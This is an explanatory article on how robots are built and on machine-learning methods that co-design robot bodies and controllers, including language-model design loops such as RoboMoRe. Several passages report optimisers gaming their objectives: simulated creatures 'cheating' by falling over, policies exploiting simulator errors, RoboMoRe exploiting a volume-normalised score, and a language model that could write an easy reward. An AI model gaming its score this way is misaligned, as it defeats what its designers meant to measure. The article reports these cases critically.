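# Can robots build robots? AI in robot design and in the automated production of robots

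## What are the parts of a robot, and how is one designed and built?

A robot is a machine that moves under the control of a program. ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines it as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. Factories have used robots since the 1960s, mainly to weld, paint and carry the parts of other products, and robot makers also use them to make robots. Engineers now also use machine learning to search for new robot designs and to train the programs that control machines on assembly lines. Several makers of humanoids (robots with two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions) have put them to work in their own plants, and advertise this as robots building robots. What that phrase means in practice depends on what is inside a robot and how much work goes into making one.

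### The parts

An industrial arm is a chain of rigid links and powered joints that runs from a base to a wrist. The tool at the wrist, such as a gripper or a welding gun, is called the end-effector and counts as a separate item. A nearby cabinet usually holds the control electronics. Kawasaki Robotics' *The Ins & Outs of Industrial Robot Arms* lists four especially important parts inside the arm: the actuator, reduction gear, encoder and transmission. Humanoid makers generally use "actuator" more broadly, to mean the whole unit that moves a joint, including the motor, the reduction gear and the encoder, a sensor that measures the joint's angle. Many actuators also contain a driver, the circuit board that feeds current to the motor.

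A reducer is a precision gearbox. An electric motor spins fast but produces little torque, or turning force, and a reducer trades speed for torque so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. With a gear ratio of $N$, and friction left aside,

$$\omega_{\text{joint}} = \frac{\omega_{\text{motor}}}{N}, \qquad \tau_{\text{joint}} = N\,\tau_{\text{motor}},$$

where $\omega$ is speed and $\tau$ is torque. The humanoid in *AGILOped* (2025) has actuators with a ratio of 36 that deliver up to 40 newton-metres, enough to hold about four kilograms at the end of a one-metre arm. High ratios have a cost, though. Seen from the joint, the motor's own inertia grows with $N^2$, so a heavily geared leg yields less to an outside push, and its gears take more of the shock of each footfall.

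Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, count 20 to 40 reducers, or gearboxes, in a typical humanoid and rate them the component closest to limiting production. Load-bearing joints such as the thighs use planetary gearboxes, elbows often use cycloidal ones, and strain wave gears fit tight spaces such as wrists. *Building Humanoid Robots* (2023), a guide from the motor maker Kollmorgen, rates planetary gears well on cost and efficiency but badly on backlash, the play between teeth when a motion reverses. It rates strain wave gears well on backlash but badly on cost and efficiency.

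A strain wave gear has only three basic components, according to Harmonic Drive's *Strain Wave Gearing*. The wave generator is a thin bearing on an oval cam. It sits inside the flexspline, a thin-walled steel cup with teeth around the outside, and bends the cup into an oval. At the two ends of the oval, the cup's teeth press into the circular spline, a rigid ring with teeth on the inside. The cup usually has two teeth fewer than the ring, so each turn of the cam shifts the cup by two teeth. With a 200-tooth cup, the motor must therefore turn the cam 100 times to turn the joint once.

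*Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (Chi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) includes a parts list that gives a rough idea of how a humanoid's cost is divided. The robot is 0.8 metres tall, weighs 16 kilograms and costs $4,312 in parts at US prices. Its 22 actuators account for $3,512 of that. The computer costs $129, the battery $70, and the inertial measurement unit, which senses tilt and rotation, $13. One of the larger actuators costs $188, including $129 for the motor and $3 for the encoder. The list understates what reducers would cost in an industrial humanoid, which needs metal ones, because Chi and colleagues print theirs in plastic for a few dollars.

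Commercial machines add hands, more sensors and a skin. The American company Figure puts a camera in each palm of its Figure 03 humanoid, along with fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams, and covers the body in foam and washable textiles. Software runs in layers. *Arcadian* (Shen, Ramos Salinas and colleagues, 2026) describes a university humanoid of the same name, about a metre tall, whose onboard computer sends target positions to eleven leg and waist actuators 50 times a second. The driver inside each actuator adjusts the torque to reach them.

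### From raw metal to a tested robot

The motor in a joint with a strain wave reducer starts as thin sheets of electrical steel. People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026) describes a grade 0.2 millimetres thick that a Chinese steelmaker developed for humanoids, which typically contain 40 to 50 motors. Presses stamp the sheets into slotted rings, which are stacked into a core, and a winding machine lays copper wire through the slots. Figure's *BotQ*, the company's account of its factory, lists motor winding among the specialised processes used to make its parts.

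The flexspline takes longer. EMAG's *Flexspline machining for harmonic reducers*, from a company that sells the machine tools, describes the sequence. A lathe turns a steel blank to rough shape. Heat treatment, which includes cooling in liquid nitrogen, hardens the steel, and a second lathe operation finishes the hardened surfaces. After another tempering, a honing tool smooths the inner bore, which becomes the reference for the later steps. A rotating cutter called a hob then makes between 100 and 400 teeth around the outside, and the last steps remove burrs and clean the part. The wall is less than a millimetre thick and ordinary clamps would bend it, so EMAG grips the cup from inside with a hydraulic mandrel that expands evenly. The finished part may wobble by no more than 5 micrometres as it turns. EMAG's *Precision components for humanoid robots* gives a limit of 3 micrometres for the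 wave generator.

These are the steps that demand precision, which comes from the machine rather than the operator's hand. A stiff base damps vibration, water cools the spindles, and a clamp holds every part the same way. Machines can also do this work largely unattended. *Introduction of Factories*, by the Japanese robot maker FANUC, describes cells in which robots load the machine tools that cut robot parts, with no one present on nights and weekends.

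The next step is subassembly, in which the motor, reducer, encoder, bearings and driver go into a housing with a measured dose of grease. Figure automated the greasing because a dispensing machine controls the amount and position better than a worker with a grease gun. Engineers can check an actuator by coupling it to a second motor that resists it and comparing the actuator's torque reading with a sensor's measurement. The Robot Report, a trade publication, notes that a sealed module like this requires less wiring and assembly later than separate motors, gearboxes and controllers.

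Final assembly requires the most dexterity. At a plant in Foshan that People's Daily Online visited, the arms, legs, torso and head are assembled at the same time at separate stations, and technicians work beside automated equipment on the structure, wiring and sensors. Cables are hard to handle because they are limp and lie differently each time. Someone has to thread each cable through a hollow joint, leave enough slack for the joint to turn, and seat a connector partly by feel. Fabric is no easier to handle, and in a Shanghai workshop a worker sews the outer coverings for humanoids. All of this work requires continual small corrections because the materials shift, though it doesn't require micrometre precision.

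The robot then needs calibration. An encoder measures an angle from its own zero, so the software needs the position of that zero relative to the limb. Cameras and force sensors need similar corrections. Li Deping of Jinan University told People's Daily Online that the industry has no common component standards, so each model needs its own calibration of motion and force control. Li considers this a serious obstacle to mass-producing robots that all perform alike.

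Testing is the last step in building a robot. In an April 2026 account of its production, Figure reported more than 50 inspection points along the line and over 80 functional tests on each finished robot, plus thousands of cycles of squats, shoulder presses and jogging to expose early failures. Its first-pass yield, the share of units that pass inspection without rework, was just over 80% for whole robots and 99.3% for batteries. Nearly one robot in five therefore needed someone to find and fix a fault, which is hard to automate because faults vary.

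### How engineers design a robot without AI

Design starts from requirements. Shen and colleagues wanted a humanoid tall enough to use a workbench, cheap enough for a teaching laboratory, and free of parts that need computer-controlled (CNC) milling. Designers then make choices that constrain one another, usually starting with the actuator. The AGILOped team bought ready-made units at $545 each because developing their own would have taken too much time and effort. *Design of a 3-DOF Hopping Robot with an Optimized Gearbox* (2025) describes a custom-built actuator, with the number of teeth on each gear chosen to leave the widest possible hollow shaft for cables while keeping the gearbox light and clear of the frame.

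Engineers draw the parts in computer-aided design (CAD) software and test them in simulation before making them. For Arcadian's shin, Shen and colleagues used finite element analysis, which divides a part into small pieces and computes how each deforms under load. They applied 196.2 newtons, the robot's weight, to a plastic shell and to the same shell with an aluminium plate inside. The plate made the shin 8.3 times stiffer and cut the peak stress in the plastic by 46%. They then measured friction and inertia in sample motors on a test bench, built the robot and had it walk.

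Engineers use what they learn from a prototype to design the next version. Figure ran its second-generation humanoid for 11 months at a BMW plant and also timed every step of building it. The number of parts and slow milling accounted for most of the build time, so Figure gave the third generation fewer parts and makes many of them with moulds, dies and presses. Some parts that took over a week to mill now take under 20 seconds to make. Building each version is slow even for a small robot. Chi and colleagues allow about a week for parts to arrive, up to a week for printing and three days for assembly. Simulating a change takes almost no time by comparison, and automated design methods exploit that difference.

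### The machine learning involved

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller, or policy, written $\pi$, is the program that turns sensor readings into commands to the actuators, and nowadays it is usually a neural network. At each time step $t$ a reward function returns a number, for instance a high one when a walking robot keeps to the requested speed and a low one when it falls. In the notation of Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, training looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

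$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R_t\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Engineers write the reward function, and the result is only as good as their choice of what to score.

Trial and error on a physical robot is slow and breaks things, so most of it happens in simulation, where graphics processors can run thousands of robots at once. The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when the result moves to a physical machine. Simulators treat flexible parts as rigid, simplify friction and contact, and tend to leave out gear backlash, motor delay and the drop in battery voltage under load. A policy can score well in simulation by exploiting these errors. Engineers try to narrow the gap by measuring the real robot and correcting the simulator, or by randomly varying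 the simulated physics during training so that the policy works across a range of conditions. These methods now succeed fairly often for walking. Figure reports that a stair-climbing policy worked on hardware with no further training. Arcadian crossed a laboratory, turned and came back, though it relied on motion-capture cameras in the room and Shen and colleagues call its walking "not yet perfect". Aljalbout and colleagues single out contact-rich handling, which makes up nearly all of assembly, as especially troublesome.

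A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's joint positions, and outputs movements. Kadam and Parsa explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) that developers start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters. One well-known model learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data, largely recorded while people steered the robots by remote control, and newer ones add video of people using their hands. Because these models compute only a few times a second, they output a short sequence of future actions at once, which the robot carries out smoothly. They are attractive because one model can attempt many tasks on request, but their reliability is less settled. Kadam and Parsa review evidence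 that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

### What "robots build robots" can mean

In its weakest sense, the phrase means that robots do some of the tasks on the line. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that humanoids at a factory of the Chinese company UBTECH are "making other robots". It lists their tasks alongside human staff as unstacking, palletising, loading and transport, which are useful but are not assembly.

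A stronger claim is that a whole production line runs without people, while the company still buys in parts. Such a line could turn motors, reducers and circuit boards into finished robots overnight, but making those parts would take as much labour at the suppliers as before. Figure, which assembles its own actuators, hands and batteries, still depends on hundreds of suppliers.

The strongest claim is that machines make everything that goes into a robot, including the machines that make its parts. That includes the steel, the magnets and the chips, as well as the hobbing machine that cut the flexspline and that machine's spindles, bearings and cutters. Running an unattended assembly line successfully is weak evidence that this is feasible, because most of the processes are different.

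"General-purpose" is also ambiguous, since it can describe a body, a controller or a factory. A body is general-purpose if it can do many different tasks without being rebuilt. An ordinary factory arm meets that standard to a degree, and ISO's definition of an industrial robot includes the words "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". A dedicated machine, by contrast, is built for one or a few operations on one product. A controller is general-purpose if the same program can handle many tasks, ideally including some it never met in training. An arm that repeats one weld for ten years has a fairly general body and a completely specialised controller. The reverse also occurs. Denain and Rivière point to the company Physical Intelligence, which gets high precision from learned controllers on simple grippers. Figure claims both kinds of generality when it calls Figure 03 "truly general-purpose",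 but evidence that the hands are general-purpose doesn't show that the software is.

A factory is general-purpose if it can switch to different products. The usual building block is the flexible cell, a workstation of programmable arms and tools that can switch between products. According to Cao Yu of the robot maker Leju, the Foshan plant can change from one humanoid model to another in a few minutes with new production instructions. This is a much narrower ability than making gearboxes one week and milling machines the next. A general-purpose factory does not need any general-purpose robots, since a large enough collection of dedicated machines can make a wide range of things.

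## How does a program search for a robot's body and controller?

Lengthening a robot's legs changes the force its hips need, so an engineer who changes the body usually has to retune the controller too. Co-design means optimising the body and controller together. Nearly all of this work happens in simulation. A person supplies the simulator, the range of bodies the program may try, and a score, such as the distance the robot walks in ten seconds.

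### Why the search is expensive

Write $m$ for the morphology, $\pi$ for the controller and $J(m,\pi)$ for the score that a body earns under a controller. Co-design looks for

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m}\; J\big(m, \pi^*(m)\big), \qquad \text{where}\quad \pi^*(m) = \arg\max_{\pi}\; J(m,\pi).$$

A program searches for a controller within its search for a body, because it can score a body fairly only after training a controller for it. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than a hundred studies, describes this nested search as the most widely adopted approach. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) still uses it, training a separate neural network for each candidate body.

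If training one controller takes an hour on one graphics processor (GPU), trying 1,000 bodies takes about six weeks on that processor, and 1,000 is a tiny sample of the possible bodies. In *When Search Becomes Memory*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to help search for soft robots on a flat 10 × 10 grid, where each cell is either empty or holds one of four materials. That allows $5^{100}$ layouts, which is more than $10^{69}$. Each search tries 1,000 of them and trains a controller for each over 512,000 simulation steps, or about half a billion steps in total.

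Testing each new body with the old controller avoids training a new one, but it rejects good bodies. Suppose the current robot scores 10. A version with longer legs could reach 14 with a controller of its own, but scores 6 with the one it inherits. The program compares 6 with 10 and discards the better body. *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* (Cheney, Bongard and colleagues, 2017) also uses the example of longer legs, and explains that the old controller applies the old force at the hip, which is too weak to swing the longer leg. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) compares the body to an interface between the controller and the world, which even a small change to the body can scramble. The search then converges prematurely, meaning that it settles on an early body and afterwards improves only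 the controller.

Cheney and colleagues tested a remedy on simulated soft robots built from small cubes of muscle and passive tissue on a 5 × 5 × 5 grid. Under ordinary selection, the best robots from 30 runs travelled an average of 21.7 cube-lengths. In a second set of runs, they changed only the rule for discarding robots. To displace a robot, a rival now had to score better and have spent no more time adapting to its own body. New bodies therefore competed mainly with other new bodies while their controllers adapted. The average rose by 47%, to 32.0 cube-lengths.

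*Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026) reports that changing the protocol for training controllers also changes which bodies appear optimal. The body that a search returns is therefore best for a given task, simulator and training method. The methods below all save time by estimating $J(m,\pi^*(m))$ more roughly or by evaluating fewer bodies.

### Evolutionary search

In 1994 the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures built from rigid blocks. A typical run began with 300 random creatures. The program scored each one, kept the best fifth, and refilled the population with altered copies and combinations of the survivors. His *Evolved Virtual Creatures* lists swimming, walking, jumping, following, and fighting over a green cube among the tasks, and shows outtakes in which creatures found "unexpected methods of cheating". For example, a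 tall creature could earn a high walking speed by falling over, so Sims let each creature settle on the ground before testing it.

Progress after that was slower than the growth in computing power would suggest. Cheney and colleagues counted about six segments per creature in Sims's figures and, as of 2017, found no significant increase in size or complexity in surveys of later work. They blame premature convergence, in which the search settles on a design too early. Other researchers have blamed the search algorithms, the way programs encode bodies, or tasks too simple to reward a complicated body.

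Current programs usually use evolution to change the body, by adding or removing limbs or making small random changes to lengths and masses, and reinforcement learning to train the controller. *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* (2026) cites tests on a standard set of soft-robot tasks that support this division. In those tests, genetic algorithms were strong at finding bodies, but reinforcement learning produced better controllers than evolution on most tasks.

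Evolution works with any score and any kind of change to the body, including changes that no formula describes smoothly, such as adding a fifth leg. But it needs many trials, often thousands of simulations per generation according to the survey by Wang and colleagues. Some programs save time by repeatedly discarding the worse half of the bodies. They might train 1,000 bodies for three minutes each, keep the better half, train those for six minutes more, and continue doubling the time. After four rounds, the last 125 bodies have trained for 45 minutes each, and the whole search has used 200 GPU-hours instead of the 750 needed to train all 1,000 for that long. The risk, which Cheney and colleagues identified, is that a body that is slow to learn drops out early.

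Other programs protect variety directly. They sort bodies into a grid by traits such as total size and amount of muscle, and keep the best robot in each cell even if robots in other cells score higher. But someone has to choose traits that matter, and the number of cells grows quickly with the number of traits.

### Sharing controllers and predicting scores

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so a robot's controller stops working if the robot gains a knee. A shared controller avoids this by treating the robot as a graph, with limbs as nodes and joints as the links between them. The same small network runs at every limb. It takes in that limb's sensor readings and messages from other limbs, and outputs a torque for the limb's joint. A body with more limbs runs more copies of the network. The program can train one controller on many bodies at once and try it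 on a new body with little or no extra training.

Sharing a controller works only if the bodies are similar enough for the same skills to transfer. A body unlike those the controller trained on may also score lower than it should, which is a milder form of the problem with the longer legs. Many programs therefore start with the shared controller and train it further on each promising body.

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LACE-CRAFT*, measured how much it helps to start training from an existing controller. Their program gives each new body a copy of the current robot's controller and then trains that copy. When they started every new controller from scratch instead, the final score fell to 44% of the full method's on a simulated swimmer and 59% on a two-legged walker. On three other robots it fell less, to between 86% and 93%. These figures come from one search per robot, so chance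 may account for some of the smaller differences. The copying also works only if the new body has the same joints in the same order, so the program can't use it when adding a leg.

A program can also predict a body's score without training a controller for it. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the bodies tested so far, then selects the next body to test, one whose predicted score is high or very uncertain. In their survey, Wang and colleagues cite a four-legged robot whose designers trained one controller for a range of leg springs, then used Bayesian optimisation to choose the springs. Predictions are less reliable for complex bodies, and Wang and colleagues consider accurate predictors essential to making co-design work at larger scale.

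### Limiting the search to plausible bodies

Most random assemblies of parts are useless as robots. A grammar excludes many of them in advance. It starts from a symbol such as "body" and applies rules that replace symbols with parts or more symbols. One rule might turn "body" into a segment with a pair of legs followed by another "body", and another might end the chain with a plain segment. Every robot the rules can produce has legs in pairs and joints only where joints can go. RoboGrammar, a 2020 system that the survey describes, searches through sequences of these rules for robots suited to a particular terrain. It moves each candidate with a controller that plans ahead using the simulator's physics, so it doesn't have to train a neural network for every body.

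Grammars make designs easier to manufacture and let engineers build in what they already know, such as symmetry. However, an expert has to write the rules, and the search can't find a good robot that the rules exclude. An assembly that follows the rules can still be a bad machine. For example, the rules may allow a leg at a place where a printed bracket would break under the load.

Generative models learn what bodies look like from examples instead of rules. One common type, the variational autoencoder, learns to compress each example into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the body from that list. A search can then adjust a few dozen numbers instead of thousands of coordinates, and small changes to the numbers usually give small changes in shape. Diffusion models, the kind behind many image generators, start from random noise and remove it in steps until a shape appears. DiffuseBot,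 a 2023 system for soft robots, uses feedback from a simulator at each step to push the shape towards one that performs well.

Once trained, a generative model can serve many tasks. But according to the survey, training usually takes large datasets and a lot of simulation, and the model may still produce invalid bodies. A model trained on existing designs also tends to produce similar ones, so its ability to find new designs depends on how varied the examples were.

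### Building the body before moving it

Reinforcement learning can design a robot's body as well as control it if the steps of building the body are treated as actions. A single training run then improves both, without a separate search over body designs. *BodyGen* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the strongest versions of this idea.

Each episode starts from a simple body with a few limbs. For every limb, a neural network chooses whether to add a limb to it, delete it (if no other limb hangs from it) or leave it alone. After several rounds the layout is final, and the network sets the length and size of each limb and the range and maximum torque of each joint. The robot then moves, and on flat ground its reward is its speed minus a small penalty for effort.

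Two difficulties had held this approach back. The first was assigning credit to building actions, since adding a leg brings no reward until the robot walks. The usual discounting of later rewards makes sense for a single step but not for a leg that the robot uses throughout the episode. BodyGen therefore credits each building action with the undiscounted sum of rewards in the episode, $U_t$, minus the total that the network predicted, $V(s_t)$.

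The other difficulty is keeping track of limbs while the body changes. If a program numbers the limbs from front to back, adding one changes the number of every limb after it, and the controller treats a knee as an ankle. BodyGen labels each limb by its path from the central limb, such as "second branch of the first branch", which stays the same when limbs are added elsewhere. Removing these labels cut the score on the hardest of three gliding tasks from 10,798 to 109, but made almost no difference on the swimming task.

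Lu and colleagues compared BodyGen with earlier methods on ten simulated tasks, using four random seeds. BodyGen scored highest on all ten, beating the strongest competitor by an average of 60%. Its network has 1.43 million parameters. A run takes less than 30 hours on one GPU, whereas co-design for simulated walkers and swimmers used to require a computing cluster. By their count, an evolutionary method in the comparison had to train 395 separate models.

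The method needs a fast simulator and rewards frequent enough to guide learning. It is also prone to premature convergence, in which the body and controller may settle early into a mediocre combination. The survey calls this a persistent challenge for methods that train the two together. Lu and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation and list transfer to physical robots as future work.

### Following gradients through the simulator

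Evolution and reinforcement learning treat the simulator as a black box: they put a robot in and read off a score. A differentiable simulator also reports how the score would change if any part of the robot changed slightly. At each time step it computes the next state from the present state $s_t$, the control signal $a_t$ and the body, $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, m)$. If $F$ has derivatives, the chain rule carries the final error $\mathcal{L}$ (say, how far the robot stopped short of a goal) back through every step. With the control signals held fixed,

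$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dm} = \sum_{t} \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial m}.$$

The program then changes the body slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. It can adjust the controller in the same pass. This method saves more computation as the number of design parameters grows. Testing changes to 1,000 dimensions one at a time would take 1,000 extra simulations, whereas one forward and one backward pass can compute how all 1,000 affect the error. Researchers have used this method to shape soft bodies with thousands of small elements.

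Gradient-based search fails where the physics or the design does not vary smoothly. A foot's motion changes abruptly when it hits the ground, and accurate differentiable models of contact, fluids and soft materials are still limited. A program can use gradients to make a leg a centimetre longer, but ordinarily not to add another leg. The search also leads only to the nearest good design, which may be far from the best one. Many of these studies use simple controllers that play back a fixed sequence of torques, and according to the survey, the resulting behaviour is relatively simple too.

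### When a better controller is enough

All these methods assume that the body is worth changing. In principle it can't hurt to look. If the search includes the original body $\bar m$, then

$$\max_{m}\, J\big(m,\pi^*(m)\big) \;\ge\; J\big(\bar m,\pi^*(\bar m)\big).$$

But this is true only if the search finishes. With a limited budget, time spent on new bodies leaves less time to train the controller.

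Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Design Is Powerful and Not Free*, compared the two uses of time on a simulated arm with two joints, moving in a plane. The arm starts from a fixed pose and must bring its tip to a target among fixed obstacles. In the control-only condition, a genetic algorithm adjusted the weights of a small neural network with seven inputs and 1,378 parameters. In the co-design condition it also adjusted the lengths of the arm's two links, within bounds, and the network received those lengths as two extra inputs. Both conditions ran for the same number of generations and minimised the same quantity,

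$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t - x^*\rVert^2 + \lambda\, C,$$

where $p_t$ is the position of the tip, $x^*$ is the target, and $C$ is a penalty for collisions with weight $\lambda$.

On one target that Zhang and colleagues report in detail, co-design levelled off at a loss of about 0.02 after 20 to 30 generations, while control-only search needed about 100 generations and stopped at about 0.03. Neither arm hit anything, so co-design's lower loss came from reaching the target more accurately.

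They then repeated the comparison over a grid of targets in five obstacle layouts. Co-design helped most near obstacles and near the limit of the arm's reach. It typically cut the final error by centimetres in the sectors facing obstacles, and in its best regions it won about 60 to 65% of the time, against 35 to 42% for control-only. In open space the two were about equal, and sometimes the fixed arm did better. Zhang and colleagues give several reasons why co-design sometimes lost. The larger search converged more slowly. Some arms were so specialised for one target that they did worse on nearby ones. Others had longer links to reach a distant target, and the extra inertia made them overshoot.

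The general pattern is believable, because no controller can make an arm reach past its own length, and an already suitable arm gains little from a redesign. The numbers are less convincing, because a genetic algorithm is a weak way to train a neural network, and a better-trained fixed arm might have narrowed the gap. The study's text and captions also disagree about the locations of some of the few individual targets it discusses and, in one case, about which method did better.

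Wen and colleagues build the same choice into their program. In each round it trains the current robot further and trains six altered robots for the same number of steps each. The program keeps the best of these seven for the next round, or the current robot as it stood if none of them beats it. In the one search they describe round by round, on a simulated four-legged robot, an altered robot won the first round by 54,646 to 40,342. Further training of the unchanged robot won the next two, and in the last round nothing beat the existing robot. This suggests that changing the body helps more than further training early in a search but not later, though a single search can't establish it. The altered robots had six chances to win against one, and each also had a new reward function, so the new body may not fully explain the first win.

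An engineer should first check whether the robot's existing body can do the task. A search over bodies is likely to help if the robot can't reach or lift an object or fit into a space, but training the controller takes less effort if the robot only moves badly.

### Walking robots, arms and grippers

Most results in the field concern locomotion, as do all ten BodyGen tasks and the five benchmarks that Wen and colleagues used. Walking suits the method because distance is easy to measure and the robot has to touch only the ground. *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) goes a little further by including a pushing task, in which the robot has to move around and apply force precisely. Zhang and colleagues describe systematic co-design for handling objects as still at an early stage.

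The simulated bodies also leave out most of what makes a robot hard to build. BodyGen describes a joint by its range and maximum torque. It doesn't choose a motor or reducer, route a cable through the joint or check whether anyone sells a part with those properties. Its output is closer to a specification than to a set of drawings. Most searches also design one robot for one task, such as crossing one kind of terrain. The survey by Wang and colleagues contrasts this with the human body, which can do many things without a redesign.

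According to the survey, grippers and tools have seen more practical progress than whole robots, and several of these designs have been built. One reason is that they can need almost no inner loop. If a gripper only closes, the program has no controller to train and can use all its computation to search for the shape of the fingers. Researchers have used diffusion models to shape fingers for particular objects, grammars to lay out the linkages of tendon-driven grippers, and gradients to shape a hand and plan its motion together. Zhang and colleagues cite a study that optimised the stiffness of soft fingers along with the grasp. The resulting fingers outperformed hand-made designs in simulation and physical tests.

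There is less work on whole arms, although some of it aims at more than one task. The survey describes a system that combines Bayesian optimisation with early elimination of weak candidates. The resulting arms did better both on the tasks used in the search and on other tasks, but the system ran only in simulation. A new gripper is much easier to adopt than a new arm, because it bolts to the wrist of an arm the factory already owns.

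## What can language models do in robot design?

Evolutionary search changes robot bodies largely at random, and testing each change requires training a controller. A language model has learned from large amounts of text and code, including descriptions of robots, so its suggestions may be better than random ones. In most of the systems below, a language model proposes designs, ordinary software trains a controller for each one, and a simulator measures how well the robot moves.

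Researchers leave the final choice to the simulator because language models are bad at judging close cases. *Large Language Models as Natural Selector for Embodied Soft Robot Design* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that models struggled to tell apart soft robots with small differences in performance. *Bridging Language and Physics* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues), which covers flexible robots that bend along their length, describes language models as ineffective where the physical interactions are complex.

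### The jobs a language model can take

The simplest job is to fill in a body's dimensions. *RoboMoRe* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model the simulator's description of a robot with the dimensions blanked out. For Ant, a standard four-legged test robot, ten numbers set the radius of the torso and the position and thickness of the leg segments. This lets the model lengthen a leg but not add one. *RoboMorph* (Qiu, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) has the model write out grammar rules adapted from RoboGrammar, which lets it choose the number of limbs and add wheels. A compiler rejects any design that breaks the rules. Sontakke, Kumar and Ha (2026) want to avoid hand-written rules, so *RobotDesignGPT* relies on the general knowledge of models trained on images and text.

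A language model can also write the reward function that trains the controller, as a few lines of Python. This is useful because different bodies suit different ways of moving. In a test by Fang and colleagues, a short-legged Ant travelled 109 units when the reward encouraged rolling and 37 when it encouraged jumping. A long-legged Ant managed 5 units by rolling and 60 by jumping. Co-design then becomes a search over pairs of a body $m$ and a reward $r$,

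$$\max_{m,\,r}\; J\big(m,\, \pi^*_r(m)\big),$$

where $\pi^*_r(m)$ is the controller that training produces for that body under that reward. The score $J$ has to stay the same for every pair, or the language model could win by writing a reward that is easy to earn.

*Debate2Create* (Qiu and Cygan, 2025) uses several copies of one language model. One copy proposes a body, another points out why it may be hard to control, and the first revises it before any training starts. Four more copies comment on the speed, stability, energy use and novelty of the best robot in each round. In one search, the stability critic flagged that Ant was only marginally upright. The designer widened its stance and enlarged its torso, and the next round's score was 33% higher. Wen and colleagues give their critic video frames of the current robot moving, along with measurements of its path, and the critic suggests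 what is going wrong.

Wang, Xu and colleagues use a language model to keep notes. Their program, Auto-Robotist, stores general body types such as "portal frame", rules about what helps or harms each type, and the test results behind every rule. Rules that keep failing lose influence. The program includes the relevant notes when it prompts the model for the next design, without ever changing the model's weights.

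A language model can turn a written requirement into equations, which a conventional solver then uses to choose the design. *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp, 2026) uses this method to select motors, batteries and other components from catalogues.

| Study | Language model | Designs trained per search | Main comparison | Tested outside simulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
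| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | 125, plus refinement | Standard robots, Bayesian optimisation, reward-only search | No |
| Qiu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,600 | RoboGrammar's best designs | No |
| *Debate2Create* | GPT-5.2 | 80 | The same model without feedback, and four other baselines | No |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 250 to 1,000 | Genetic algorithm | No |
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol | 30, plus 4 rounds of further training | Debate2Create | One printed robot walked indoors |
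| Wilhelm and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | None (a solver chooses parts) | Direct choice by the same model, and an expert's equations | No, designs compared by calculation |

### One full loop: RoboMoRe

RoboMoRe starts with a coarse search. The language model receives a description of the task, the simulator code with the reward removed, and the robot's file with the dimensions blanked out. It proposes a body, then receives that proposal with an instruction to suggest one that is "quite different". This repeats until there are 25 bodies. It writes five reward functions in the same way.

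The program then trains a controller for all 125 combinations. Each training run takes about 15 minutes on a machine with one graphics processor and 24 processor cores, so the coarse search takes about 31 hours if the runs go one after another. The program keeps the best 5%, or about six pairs.

The second stage refines each of these pairs by changing the body and the reward in turn. The language model receives earlier bodies with their scores and proposes a better one. The program trains the new body under the current reward and keeps it only if the score rises. The model then rewrites the reward, and the program tests the new reward on the current body. The stage ends when neither change helps. Fang and colleagues describe these steps as following a gradient, but the model guesses from past results without computing any derivatives.

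For Ant, the best reward that came out of this process was

$$r = w\,v_x - w\,\lvert v_y - 0.5\rvert - c(a) + h,$$

where $v_x$ is forward speed, $v_y$ is sideways speed, $c(a)$ is the cost of effort, $h$ is a bonus for staying in a healthy posture, and $w$ is a weight. It pays the robot to drift sideways at a moderate speed, which few engineers would think to ask for. The final score ignores the drift and counts only results.

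RoboMoRe beat every baseline on all eight tasks, often by wide margins. On Ant it scored 31,038, against 68 for the standard robot and 707 for Bayesian optimisation. But the score is distance divided by the robot's volume, which strongly favours thin bodies. RoboMoRe's Ant went 13 times as far as the standard one, and its body was about 34 times smaller. The Ant from Bayesian optimisation went more than twice as far as RoboMoRe's, despite its much lower score. On Half-Cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, RoboMoRe's robot covered only about half the standard robot's distance but scored 41 times as high, because its body was about 77 times smaller.

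The model does not set the motors' properties, so the simulated joints stay equally strong however thin the limbs become. A physical limb has to hold a motor or transmit its force without breaking. The search budgets also differed. Bayesian optimisation tried 100 candidates and could change only the body, while the reward-writing baseline tried 80 and could change only the reward. RoboMoRe's results show that the loop is good at optimising the score it was given, but they provide little evidence about whether its robots are better machines.

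### What the language model adds to the search

Fang and colleagues also compared the model's proposals with random ones, before any refinement. The model's knowledge clearly helped on Ant, where random bodies averaged 13, the model's plain proposals averaged 137, and those from a model told to vary its designs averaged 487. On Half-Cheetah, the plain proposals were barely better than random (1,537 against 1,451), while the varied ones averaged 9,557.

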